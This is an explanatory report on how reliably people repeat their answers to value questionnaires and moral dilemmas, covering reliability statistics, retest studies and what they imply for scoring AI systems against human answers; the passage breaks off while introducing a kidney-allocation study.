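# How reliable are people's answers about their values, and what that means for comparing AI systems with humans

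## What it means for an answer about values to be reliable

In survey research and psychology, an answer is reliable to the extent that the same person would give it again to the same question. Answers about values are often unreliable in this sense. In May 1987, interviewers for the National Election Studies, a long-running survey of American voters, asked a schoolteacher about the proper level of government services. The teacher emphatically wanted more spending because education was in crisis and schools lacked money. Asked again a month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) uses this case to illustrate a common pattern. In an earlier panel of the same survey, only 45 to 55% of people gave the same answer to a policy question six months apart, and about 30%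 would have done so by chance.

Researchers now score AI systems by how closely their answers to such questions match human ones. A system that predicted the teacher's May answer perfectly would not match the June answer, so judging whether a score is good requires knowing how closely people's answers match their own earlier ones.

Researchers ask about values in several formats. Some questionnaires ask people to rate general aims. In the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how much each person is like them, which gives a mean score for each of ten values. Others, such as the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, ask how far people agree with moral statements. Dilemmas require a choice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had participants decide which of two patients should receive the only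 available kidney. In rating tasks, people judge AI output. For *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), three annotators scored models' responses on ten value dimensions. The format matters because a rating can shift by a point when the question is repeated, whereas a choice between two patients either stays the same or reverses.

### The true-score model

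The standard statistical account, classical test theory, treats every observed answer X as a sum:

X = T + E

Here E is random error and T is the person's true score, a name that misleads many readers. It means the average answer the person would give over many independent askings. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) traces the usual explanation to a story by Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washes his brain so that he forgets the question, and asks again, many times over. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no, and the proportion of yeses is his true score.

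Suppose a person would answer yes to a yes-or-no question 70% of the time. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, their true score, which is their average answer over many repetitions, is 0.7. They can never give that answer, and it may not match any conviction they hold. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who puts equity before efficiency one day and the reverse the next, though nothing relevant has changed. Averaging the two answers places the doctor between the two policies, but it does not reveal which one the doctor prefers, if either.

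Under the model, someone who says yes to a yes/no question with probability p will give two different answers, if asked twice, with probability 2p(1 − p) (Jenke and King 2026, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*). Mr. Brown, whose probability of saying yes is 0.7, would contradict himself 42% of the time. The maximum is 50%, which occurs when someone is equally likely to say yes or no.

Reliability is a property of a whole group of answers. Because random error is unrelated to people's true scores, the variances add up, var(X) = var(T) + var(E), and

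reliability = var(T) / var(X).

When people answer the same question twice with independent errors, their two answers share only T, so the correlation between the answers equals this ratio if the spread of error is the same both times. Researchers therefore estimate reliability by asking twice and correlating the answers, and call the result test-retest reliability.

Reliability depends on the population as well as the question. Suppose true scores have a variance of 2 across a mixed national sample and error has a variance of 1. Reliability is then 0.67. If we put the same question to a group of like-minded people whose true scores have a variance of only 0.5, reliability drops to 0.33, even though each person answers as steadily as people in the national sample. A reliability figure from one population may therefore be a poor guide to another.

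### Four things that go by the name of consistency

People can be almost evenly divided on a question even when most of them answer it consistently. On one of the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues repeated, participants' answers split 53 to 47 between the two patients, yet on average each participant gave their own most frequent answer 86% of the time.

That 86% measures response stability, the share of repetitions on which a person gives their own most frequent answer. With two possible answers, this share can't be less than half. A participant who tossed a coin at all 20 presentations of the pair, the most anyone could see, would still score about 59% on average. Retest agreement, the share of answers that are the same on two occasions, is lower than stability here. By the 2p(1 − p) rule, a person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on two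 occasions about 24% of the time, so their retest agreement is about 76%.

Internal consistency is a different matter again. It concerns how far the several items of one scale move together in a single sitting, and the usual index is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

Much of alpha's appeal is that it can be computed from a single session. But a passing mood that affects every answer that day will raise alpha and lower the match with answers given a week later. A related property matters for AI systems. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured whether models' answers to different World Values Survey questions are related to each other in the way people's answers are, and found that high average agreement with human data does not guarantee this.

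The terms for reliability are not settled. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares people and AI models on the Portrait Values Questionnaire and on everyday scenarios. It uses "value consistency" to mean the correlation between the values a respondent professes and the values they pick in the scenarios. As a separate check on whether people give the same answer twice, the researchers included five duplicate scenarios with the options reordered.

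Validity is whether the answers measure what the researcher thinks they measure. A person can be consistent and still be answering a different question. For example, a respondent might take "government services" to mean "schools" and say yes to more of them in each of ten interviews. The ten answers would be identical, but an analyst would be wrong to read them as a view on the size of government.

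The interviews behind the teacher's case include similar examples. Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, asked people what came to mind as they considered whether government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living. One respondent gave the conservative answer in both May and June. In May, that person worried about a duty to help the needy, but in June they did not mention that worry and gave six reasons for self-reliance instead. Another respondent weighed much the same considerations in both months but switched from the conservative to the liberal answer. So whether a person's answer changes doesn't reliably show whether their understanding of the question has changed.

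Biased wording can also make answers reliable but wrong. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. This might well produce more pro-life answers, but it would do so both times the question was asked, so they would expect people to contradict themselves about as often as before.

### Putting a number on agreement

The Pearson correlation measures whether the people who score high on one occasion also score high on the other. It ignores uniform shifts, so if everyone moves up one point, the correlation is still 1. Exact agreement, the share of identical answers, would then be zero. Exact agreement is the easiest figure to understand, but it includes some answers that match by chance.

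Cohen's kappa takes out the luck. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Krippendorff's alpha, which is different from Cronbach's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with many raters and missing ratings, and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. In its common forms, it falls when one rater is systematically harsher than another, unlike a Pearson correlation.

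Correcting for chance agreement can considerably change how reliable answers appear. For example, 100 people might answer two yes/no questions twice each, one on which most of them say yes and one that divides them evenly.

| | Most say yes | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, then yes | 70 | 40 |
| Yes, then no | 10 | 10 |
| No, then yes | 10 | 10 |
| No, then no | 10 | 40 |
| Exact agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
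| Agreement expected by chance | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |

In both columns, 20 people change their answer. In the left-hand column, 80% say yes on each day, so two unrelated sets of answers would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In the right-hand column, answers are evenly split, so the agreement expected by chance is only 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

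The lopsided question has a lower kappa, even though people were equally steady on it, because people differ less in their answers to it. Kappa here equals the Pearson correlation between the two days, which under the true-score model is the reliability, and reliability was low among the like-minded for the same reason. A program that answers yes for everybody would match 80% of the second-day answers on the lopsided question, exactly as many as people's own first-day answers do, but only 50% on the evenly divided question. Exact agreement is the natural figure to compare with a model's accuracy, but only alongside the score that such a program would get.

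The same correction makes answers to the policy questions at the start of this section look less reliable. Agreement of 45 to 55%, with 30% expected by chance, gives a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.35. Researchers can also apply the formula to models fitted to people's answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted a small statistical model to each person's kidney choices in each session, and used a measure of the same form as kappa to see how far the models from different sessions agreed.

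Correlations between raters need the same care. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics*, the three annotators of AI responses correlated with one another at 0.760 on average, and an AI judge correlated with them at 0.748. These figures measure agreement between raters, not whether any one annotator would give the same scores a week later.

### Why averages are steadier than single answers

Errors that are independent of one another tend to cancel. The average of k answers keeps all of the true-score variance and only 1/k of the error variance, and from this follows the Spearman-Brown formula. If a single answer has reliability r, the average of k answers has reliability

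kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, four answers give a reliability of (4 × 0.5)/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. Each additional answer adds less than the one before, so reaching 0.9 takes nine answers and reaching 0.95 takes nineteen.

The Spearman-Brown formula accurately predicted the reliability of averaged ratings in one study. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) asked 921 people how strongly various properties apply to various words, which is a question about meaning and not about values. For words shown without context, the intraclass correlation was 0.40 for a single rater and 0.84 for the mean of eight, the same value the formula predicts from the single-rater figure.

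This is why a ten-item value scale can be reliable even when each of its items is not. It is also why a population average is a much steadier target for a model than individual answers, where error sets a noise ceiling on any predictor's score. But averaging over people treats every difference between them as error, which is reasonable when they are estimating something they would all recognise as the same and doubtful when they hold different values. With enough participants, the 53 to 47 split over the kidney could be measured very precisely, but the group would still be divided, and a model that matched the split could be wrong about nearly half of the people in it.

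### The interval between the two askings

The true-score model assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first and that their true score hasn't changed. But as Borsboom and colleagues point out, real people learn, get tired and become familiar with the test.

When the interval is short, memory inflates agreement between the two answers. Suppose 77% of people would give the same answer twice if they didn't remember their first one, but half of all respondents do remember it and repeat it. Observed agreement rises to 88.5%. Over a long interval, real change lowers agreement. If a scale has a reliability of 0.8 and people's true scores on the two dates correlate at 0.9, the retest correlation will be about 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A reliability of 0.9 and a true-score correlation of 0.8 would produce the same figure.

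Jenke and King describe the trade-off in terms of two conditions, that people don't remember being asked the first time and that nothing material has changed since. A longer interval makes people less likely to remember but makes change more likely. It also gives people more time to drop out before the second interview, and those who do may be less steady in their answers than those who stay.

They avoided this problem by asking the same question twice within one survey. Respondents chose between two options described by lists of attributes, such as two candidates, then answered several similar-looking questions before seeing the original one again. Their views are very unlikely to have changed materially within minutes. As for memory, none of the 9,472 respondents in earlier surveys of this design mentioned seeing a repeated question. Some may have noticed without saying so, but Jenke and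 King's other checks pointed the same way. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of respondents chose differently the second time. Forgetting over months and news events can have had little effect on this figure, so it is probably the cleanest available estimate of random variation in a choice between two options, at least for questions this complex.

In the kidney studies, the researchers made it harder for people to rely on memory by swapping the patients left to right and shuffling the order of their features each time they repeated a pair. Earlier answers were easier to remember in the 1987 election interviews, which were only a month apart and required people to talk through their reasons. Zaller and Feldman thought these two features explained why answers in that study, which included the wavering teacher, were steadier than in most.

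A low retest correlation does not prove that people answered carelessly, either. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of moral view, which an AI system trained on people's choices should follow, from changes caused by fatigue or drifting attention, which it should ignore. Both lower the correlation in the same way, so researchers cannot tell from two interviews whether the teacher had reconsidered by June or would have changed back by July. They need at least a third interview to separate error from change.

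## Value questionnaires answered twice

When researchers give people the same values questionnaire twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores is usually between 0.5 and 0.85. That is reliable enough for many purposes in psychology, but a person's scores can still change a lot. People who rank ten values by importance and do it again minutes later often put a different value first.

### The instruments

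Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, devised two of the most widely used values questionnaires. Both measure ten broad values, including benevolence, power, tradition and security. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). One is "social justice", explained as correcting injustice and caring for the weak. People with little schooling struggled with such abstract terms. The Portrait Values Questionnaire is easier, as Schwartz (2023) explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, because people only say how similar they are to the person described in a short portrait. One portrait begins "It is important to him to be rich", and the six possible answers range from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

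The score for a value is the average of a person's ratings on several items. Researchers usually subtract the person's average rating across the whole questionnaire, because some people rate nearly everything as important and others keep to the middle of the scale. The result shows how much the person cares about one value, such as power, compared with the other nine.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse five foundations of morality: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items are moral statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed," which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

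*Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research* (Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz, 2012) names two dominant approaches to values in the social sciences, Schwartz's and the one behind the World Values Survey. The survey uses a short set of questions developed by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, in which people choose the most important goals for their country from a list of four: maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech.

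The World Values Survey draws a new sample of people in each wave, so its data can show how countries change but not whether an individual would give the same answer again. A retest of the Inglehart items would also have to account for current events. Schwartz cites a study in which researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", and the number of people who counted as materialists changed substantially. The jobs item yields more materialists when unemployment is high, and the prices item yields more when inflation is high. In Israel, Schwartz found that people with conservative values were the most in favor of giving the people more say, perhaps because the government at the time was pursuing policies they hated. If inflation doubled between two interviews, many people might change their answers without caring any more or less about material security in general.

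### Retests over weeks and months

For Schwartz's values, researchers often quote an average retest correlation of about 0.65. Wu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale*, cite averages of 0.65 and 0.64 from earlier studies but don't give the time between the two tests. Results reported by Schwartz and by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, show that this interval affects the correlation. The last column of the table is the plain average over the ten values.

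| Source | Instrument | Sample | Interval | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | Portrait Values Questionnaire | Israeli students | 2 weeks | 0.66–0.88 | 0.81 |
| Schwartz | Portrait Values Questionnaire | German students | 6 weeks | 0.62–0.82 | 0.73 |
| Bardi and colleagues | Schwartz Value Survey | 119 British students | 3 months | 0.48–0.76 | 0.64 |
| Bardi and colleagues | Portrait Values Questionnaire | 811 pupils, mostly in Germany | 9 months | 0.58–0.68 | 0.63 |
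| Bardi and colleagues | Schwartz Value Survey | 129 British students | 1 year | 0.50–0.70 | 0.58 |

The two British groups make the most useful comparison because they attended the same university and first filled in the same questionnaire at the start of their first year. If lasting change at a constant rate explained why the three-month correlation was only 0.64, the correlation after a year would have been about 0.17 (0.64 to the fourth power), but it was 0.58. So most of the three-month correlation's shortfall from 1 probably came from random error or from temporary moods and circumstances. However, the groups were small, and starting university may have caused a year's worth of real change in the first term.

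One-year correlations are similar in the general population. *Measuring the four higher order values in Schwartz's theory* reports correlations of 0.65 to 0.69 in a large German panel that answered a 17-item questionnaire, which groups the ten values into four.

Results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire differ more from study to study. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) includes three data sets. Graham and colleagues (2011) tested 123 students twice, about 37 days apart. Curry and colleagues (2019) tested 137 people with an average age of 53, a month apart. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) questioned 127 people three times, with gaps of two and a half years and then one year. For this last group, Rehren correlated the answers to each moral statement separately and averaged the correlations.

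| Foundation | Graham, scales, 37 days | Curry, scales, 1 month | Hatemi, single items, 2.5 years | Hatemi, single items, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

With samples of this size, each correlation could easily be off by 0.1, but the gaps between Graham's and Curry's results for harm and fairness are bigger than chance would usually produce, and the retest intervals were nearly the same. Curry's participants had correlations of 0.66 to 0.87 on another morality questionnaire that Curry's team had designed, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their lower correlations here. They may have differed less from one another about harm and fairness than Graham's students did, which would lower the correlations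 even if each person answered just as consistently. A single published retest figure for this questionnaire is therefore a weak guide to its reliability in other samples.

Hatemi's three waves also allow a rough test of whether people had changed their minds. Rehren found that people whose ratings had moved between the first two waves tended to move back between the last two, with a regression slope of −0.32. The slope would be −0.5 if only random error had moved people's answers, and about zero if every change had lasted. So error probably accounts for more of the movement than lasting changes of view do, even over gaps of a year or more.

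### Ordering ten values twice within minutes

When people answer twice within a few minutes, their values are very unlikely to have changed in between. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, ran three online experiments in which people judged the importance of Schwartz's ten values twice in one sitting. In one experiment, 101 people twice dragged the ten values into order from most to least important. In another, 100 people completed a best-worst scaling task twice. In the third, 148 people did one task and then the other.

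In best-worst scaling, people never see the whole list at once. They see five or six values at a time and pick the most important and the least important. Liang and colleagues used 11 such sets, arranged so that each value appeared six times and each pair of values appeared together three times. A value's score is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown.

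A value that someone picks as most important four times and as least important once scores (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Researchers can sort the values by score and compare the resulting order with a ranking.

The experimenters measured agreement between the two occasions with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of all pairs of values that a person put in the same order both times, minus the share they put in the opposite order. Identical lists score 1, and two random lists score about 0. Mean tau was 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best-worst scaling. Ten values make 45 pairs, so the average person reversed about 12 pairs with ranking and about 7 with best-worst scaling.

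Changes were most common in the middle of the list. The value in sixth place changed in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. The figure for sixth place is not far from the 90% expected if people had shuffled the list at random. This is partly because a value in the middle can move either up or down, but people also seem to care less about the differences there. In the third experiment, among participants who saw the same wording in both tasks, the average gap in best-worst scores was 0.40 between first and second place and 0.38 between ninth and tenth, but only about 0.11 between other adjacent places.

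The wording of the values strongly affected people's answers. The labels were either single terms, such as "benevolence", or examples, such as "helpful, honest, forgiving". For a third of the people in each of the two single-task experiments, the labels changed between the two occasions. Their mean tau was 0.31 for ranking and 0.41 for best-worst scaling, compared with 0.55 and 0.82 for people who saw the same labels twice. The overall figures of 0.47 and 0.69 average over both groups, as the percentages for first and sixth place appear to. All participants saw a table matching the terms to the examples before they began, but they still placed benevolence higher when they read "helpful, honest, forgiving", and security lower when they read "clean, national security, social order". Paraphrasing a values item in an AI benchmark may therefore reduce agreement with the original human answers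 as much as asking about a neighbouring value would.

Liang and colleagues attribute the advantage of best-worst scaling to people finding it easier to identify extremes than to distinguish between values of middling importance. The method also lets people leave middling values tied. On average, participants never chose about two of the ten values as either best or worst. A ranking would have forced them to put those two in order, perhaps a different one the next time. Each score is also based on six appearances, which limits the effect of one careless choice.

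Part of the best-worst experiment's advantage is that people answered more questions. It took 8.6 minutes on average, and the ranking experiment took 4.6. If people had ranked the list twice on each occasion and the researchers had averaged the two rankings, agreement would have risen from 0.55 to about 0.7, according to the Spearman-Brown formula. This estimate is rough because the formula is for correlations, but extra answers alone don't explain the remaining gap to the best-worst experiment's 0.82.

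With the same labels, people's rankings agreed with their best-worst choices at 0.75, while two rankings by the same person agreed at only 0.55. The 0.75 is higher than expected, because under the true-score model the agreement between two methods should not much exceed the geometric mean of their reliabilities, here about 0.67. Different people took part in each experiment, so those who ranked twice may just have been less consistent. Best-worst scaling is probably the steadier method, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

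### Stability over several years

Correlations can be low over longer periods even with best-worst scaling. Bardi and colleagues used it to survey 135 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.58. Some of the difference between the two sets of answers reflected real changes in people's values. People who had been through more upheaval, such as a bereavement, changed their answers more, and the correlations among the half with less upheaval were 0.36 to 0.68.

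Teenagers' values also change. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* followed adolescents over three years and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 for 19 narrower values. The average correlation between a person's whole value profiles at the two times was 0.66, but that figure includes the ordering that most people share, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. The correlation was 0.45 for what was distinctive about each person's profile. A program that gave every teenager the average profile would do quite well on the whole-profile measure without any information about individual teenagers.

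How steady a value is may depend on how much the person cares about it. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, gave 2,875 Australian adults a best-worst survey of 20 values in 2017 and again in 2019. Ordinary correlations between the two years' answers ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 and averaged 0.55. The researchers also used quantile correlations, which estimate how closely the two sets of answers are related at a particular point in the distribution of importance. For power over resources, the ordinary correlation was 0.57, but the quantile correlation was 0.25 at the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 at the 80th. Seventeen of the 20 values were generally more stable where importance was high. Personality traits, measured in most of the same people, did not show this pattern.

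Lake and colleagues suggest that people act on the values they care about most, and that acting on a value strengthens it. The scoring may also contribute. A value's score was the square root of the ratio of "most important" to "least important" choices, which runs from 0.25 to 4 with a neutral point at 1. This stretches the differences among important values and compresses those among unimportant ones. Quantile correlations depend on slopes in these units, so they could rise with importance even if people were equally consistent about all their values. Lake and colleagues report that best-worst scores and ordinary ratings also agreed more closely at higher importance. This supports their interpretation, though the scoring may affect that comparison too.

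In the experiments with ten values, too, the value in first place changed less often than those in the middle. If this pattern holds, an AI system has a fair chance of predicting the one or two values a person cares about most, but much of the order below them may be too unstable to predict.

### Scale scores and single items

Averaging several items usually makes a score more reliable, but how much depends on what the items have in common. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that all the items measure the same thing. Under that assumption, the average of four answers that each have a reliability of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.8. If the four items measure unrelated things, the average has a reliability of 0.5, the same as a single item, because averaging shrinks the true differences between people as much as it shrinks the errors.

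Schwartz's scales lie somewhere between these cases. He chose items to cover different sides of a value, so the items for power deal with both wealth and authority. In a sample of Israeli students, answers to the items for each value were therefore only loosely related, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.50 for power and 0.37 for tradition. Yet Israeli students' scores on these values correlated at 0.84 and 0.81 when they answered twice, two weeks apart.

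The 0.84 for power is the reliability of a score averaged over several items, so designers of an AI benchmark who borrow only the item about being rich can't cite it as evidence that human answers to that item are reliable. The item alone also doesn't measure power in Schwartz's sense, since a person who wants authority but has no interest in expensive things would score low on it. And unless the designers also ask the other items and subtract the person's average, the answer partly reflects a habit of ticking high or low.

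Direct evidence on single items is mixed. In the data Rehren assembled, answers to single moral statements correlated over two and a half years as strongly as scores on Graham's scales did over five weeks, and mostly more strongly than scores on Curry's. This suggests that the advantage of scales can be smaller than the differences between groups of people. Because the samples were different, it does not show that single items are steadier than scales.

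Many benchmarks count exact matches, which a correlation doesn't measure. Over the one-year gap in Hatemi's data, single items correlated at 0.73 to 0.83, but people's answers exactly matched their earlier ones only 55 to 66% of the time, depending on the foundation. Between 10 and 15% of answers crossed the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing.

### What a correlation of 0.70 means

Psychologists commonly treat a retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, but they don't apply the rule strictly. Bardi and colleagues write that researchers typically consider correlations like the pupils' (0.58 to 0.68) good. Wu and colleagues accepted correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 over five weeks for their questionnaire on how far people have made a value their own.

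A reliability of 0.70 is enough to study how values relate to other things across many people, as long as researchers allow for the error. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.70 and the qualities they measure correlate at 0.50, the observed correlation will be about 0.35, which is still detectable in a sample of a few hundred people.

This level of retest reliability is much less adequate for describing individuals. If scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.70 across two occasions, about one person in four will be above the median on one occasion and below it on the other. Even at 0.90, about one in seven will. If a researcher split people at the median into "high" and "low" on tradition and tested whether an AI system could predict each person's label, about a quarter of those labels would change on retesting at a correlation of 0.70.

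Group averages are far steadier than individuals' answers. Schwartz compared the two questionnaires in one sample of Israeli students. Correlations between individuals' scores on the two questionnaires ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 across the ten values. The average importance of the ten values in the whole sample correlated at 0.95 between the questionnaires.

Comparing one country's averages with another's is harder, because people in different cultures may understand or use the same items differently. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications and found no instrument that fully met the statistical standard for such comparisons. The 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire partly met it.

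## The same moral choice put to the same person again

Psychologists have also given the same people the same moral cases two or more times, usually days or weeks apart. Roughly one in seven to one in five answers on hard cases reverse from one time to the next, but almost none do on easy cases.

### One death against five, a week apart

In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Helzer and colleagues, in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), asked 122 adults to say yes or no to whether the sacrifice was appropriate in five such dilemmas, then asked them again at least eight days later. They averaged each person's five answers, and the averages from the two sessions correlated at 0.66.

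Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), used six dilemmas and a finer scale. In one, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards one. In another, a surgeon can cut a healthy patient's artery so that the patient's organs will save five others. Participants, nearly all of them British, rated each act from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not), with 4 for "neither". They rated the same acts again 6 to 8 days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories harder to recognise. The main analysis covers the 288 people who came back and passed the attention checks. Of these, 241 also gave usable answers in a third round, another 6 to 8 days later.

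| Dilemma | Correlation, rounds 1–2 | Changed rating | Crossed midpoint | Correlation, rounds 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% | 0.68 |
| Gas leak | 0.55 | 56% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% | 0.69 |
| Hostages | 0.66 | 55% | 16% | 0.74 |
| Crying baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% | 0.77 |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% | 0.74 |

The two middle columns compare the first two rounds. About half of all ratings changed in a week, by nearly two points on average, but many of these were changes of degree. Only 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse, and those moved 3.6 points on average. Another 11% or so moved onto or off "neither". The remaining three-quarters or so were on the same side both times, or at "neither" both times.

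Answers changed least often on the transplant dilemma, but its correlation was still below average. Most people probably firmly oppose killing the patient, so answers differ too little from person to person to produce a high correlation.

Both studies arrived at 0.66, but the two figures measure different things, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count theirs as a replication. Helzer's team correlated averages of five answers, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated the ratings for each dilemma separately and then averaged the correlations. If Helzer's five dilemmas all measure the same thing, the Spearman-Brown formula gives each answer a reliability of only 0.28, since averaging five such answers raises the reliability to 0.66. To the extent that the dilemmas measure different things, the single answers must have been more reliable than that. Even so, a single yes or no in Helzer's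 study was probably a good deal less reliable than a single seven-point rating in the later one.

Reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated among a few careless people. More than half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one of the six dilemmas, and only 5% repeated all six ratings exactly. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% of people would reverse on none, 40% on one and 16% on two. The actual shares were similar, at 46%, 33% and 16%.

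Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that answers to moral dilemmas are not unusually unstable, because moral questionnaires have similar retest correlations. But answers to the general moral statements that Rehren examined crossed the midpoint about as often in a year as answers to the dilemmas did in a week, so over equal intervals the answers to dilemmas may well be less stable.

### Whether people had changed their minds

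Someone who thinks a dilemma over and reaches a new view should normally still hold it a week later. But most changes did not last to the third round. If a person had reversed their answer to a dilemma between the first two rounds, the odds that they would reverse it again between the second and third were about five times as high as if they had not.

Rehren's earlier analysis of the 241 people who completed all three rounds allows a rough estimate of how much of the change in their answers was temporary. He compared the changes in the two intervals, as he did for the moral statements, and found a slope of −0.39, not far from the −0.5 that pure random error would give. If error and lasting change were each about the same size in both weeks, nearly four-fifths of the variance in the changes was temporary.

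Participants' own reports also suggest that most rating changes did not come from deliberate changes of mind. Nearly half said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. But this group accounted for only 17% of the rating changes between the first two rounds and 19% of the reversals, so its members changed their ratings about as often as everyone else. Scores on tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and resistance to tempting wrong answers did not predict who would change a rating.

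Rehren points out that people might have reasoned their way to a new answer in the second week and back to their original one in the third. Given what people reported, this seems unlikely to explain most of the changes, but the study can't rule it out.

Answers became steadier with repetition. Between the second and third rounds, the average correlation rose to 0.74 and the share of reversals fell slightly, to 12%. Dropout does not explain the higher correlation, because the same 241 people's ratings had correlated at 0.67 between the first two rounds. They may have started to remember their answers or formed a firmer view by having to give one.

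### Scores built from many verdicts

Correlations can be much higher when researchers combine dozens of verdicts into one score. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reviews a method that does this, the CNI model, which uses four versions of each story. In one story, a hospital director must decide how to handle a foreign student who has caught a rare virus. To vary the stakes for everyone else, the virus is deadly to old people and children in two versions and only causes stomach cramps in the other two. The proposed act also varies. It is either giving the student a medication that would stop the virus spreading but kill her, which a moral norm forbids, or sending her home for treatment that would save her, which a moral norm requires.

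The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person does whatever has the better consequences overall. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If neither decides the matter, they choose inaction with probability I. When the norm forbids acting, this gives

P(act, benefits exceed costs) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

P(act, costs exceed benefits) = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

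and subtracting the second line from the first leaves C. The same subtraction works when the norm requires acting. C is therefore roughly how much more often someone acts when the benefits are larger, whatever their general readiness to act.

Luke and Gawronski gave these dilemmas to American online workers twice, a month apart. Scores for sensitivity to consequences correlated at 0.81 across the two sessions, and scores for sensitivity to norms at 0.84. Single verdicts are much less steady, as the footbridge and shark cases show, but each score combines many verdicts, so one change matters little. The original set had six stories in four versions each, or 24 dilemmas, and changing one answer moves C by about 0.08. According to the review *To kill or not to kill*, researchers later doubled the set to 48 to make it more suitable for comparing individuals, which cuts the effect of one answer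 to about 0.04. Random slips in different directions also largely cancel out when the answers are combined. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 24 answers need a reliability of only about 0.15 each for their average to reach 0.81.

The third score, the general preference for inaction (I), correlated at only 0.41. Gawronski and Ng attribute this partly to its low internal consistency. This preference may be harder to measure because, in the model, only answers that neither consequences (C) nor norms (N) have settled carry information about it. If C were 0.3 and N were 0.4, that would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42% of answers.

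Helzer's team also found that combining judgments made them more consistent. In two further studies, with 130 and 327 people, participants made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how people answer, and the combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent. How willing someone is to sacrifice one person for several, compared with other people, thus seems to be a steady characteristic. This makes it a much steadier target for a benchmark of AI predictions than a person's answer to the shark dilemma.

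### Choosing who gets a kidney

Asking someone a question twice can show that their answer changed, but not how often it would change if they were asked repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues showed people pairs of kidney patients and asked them to choose one from each pair, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs. Most were new, but six appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger of the two studies. The patients in that study differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight.

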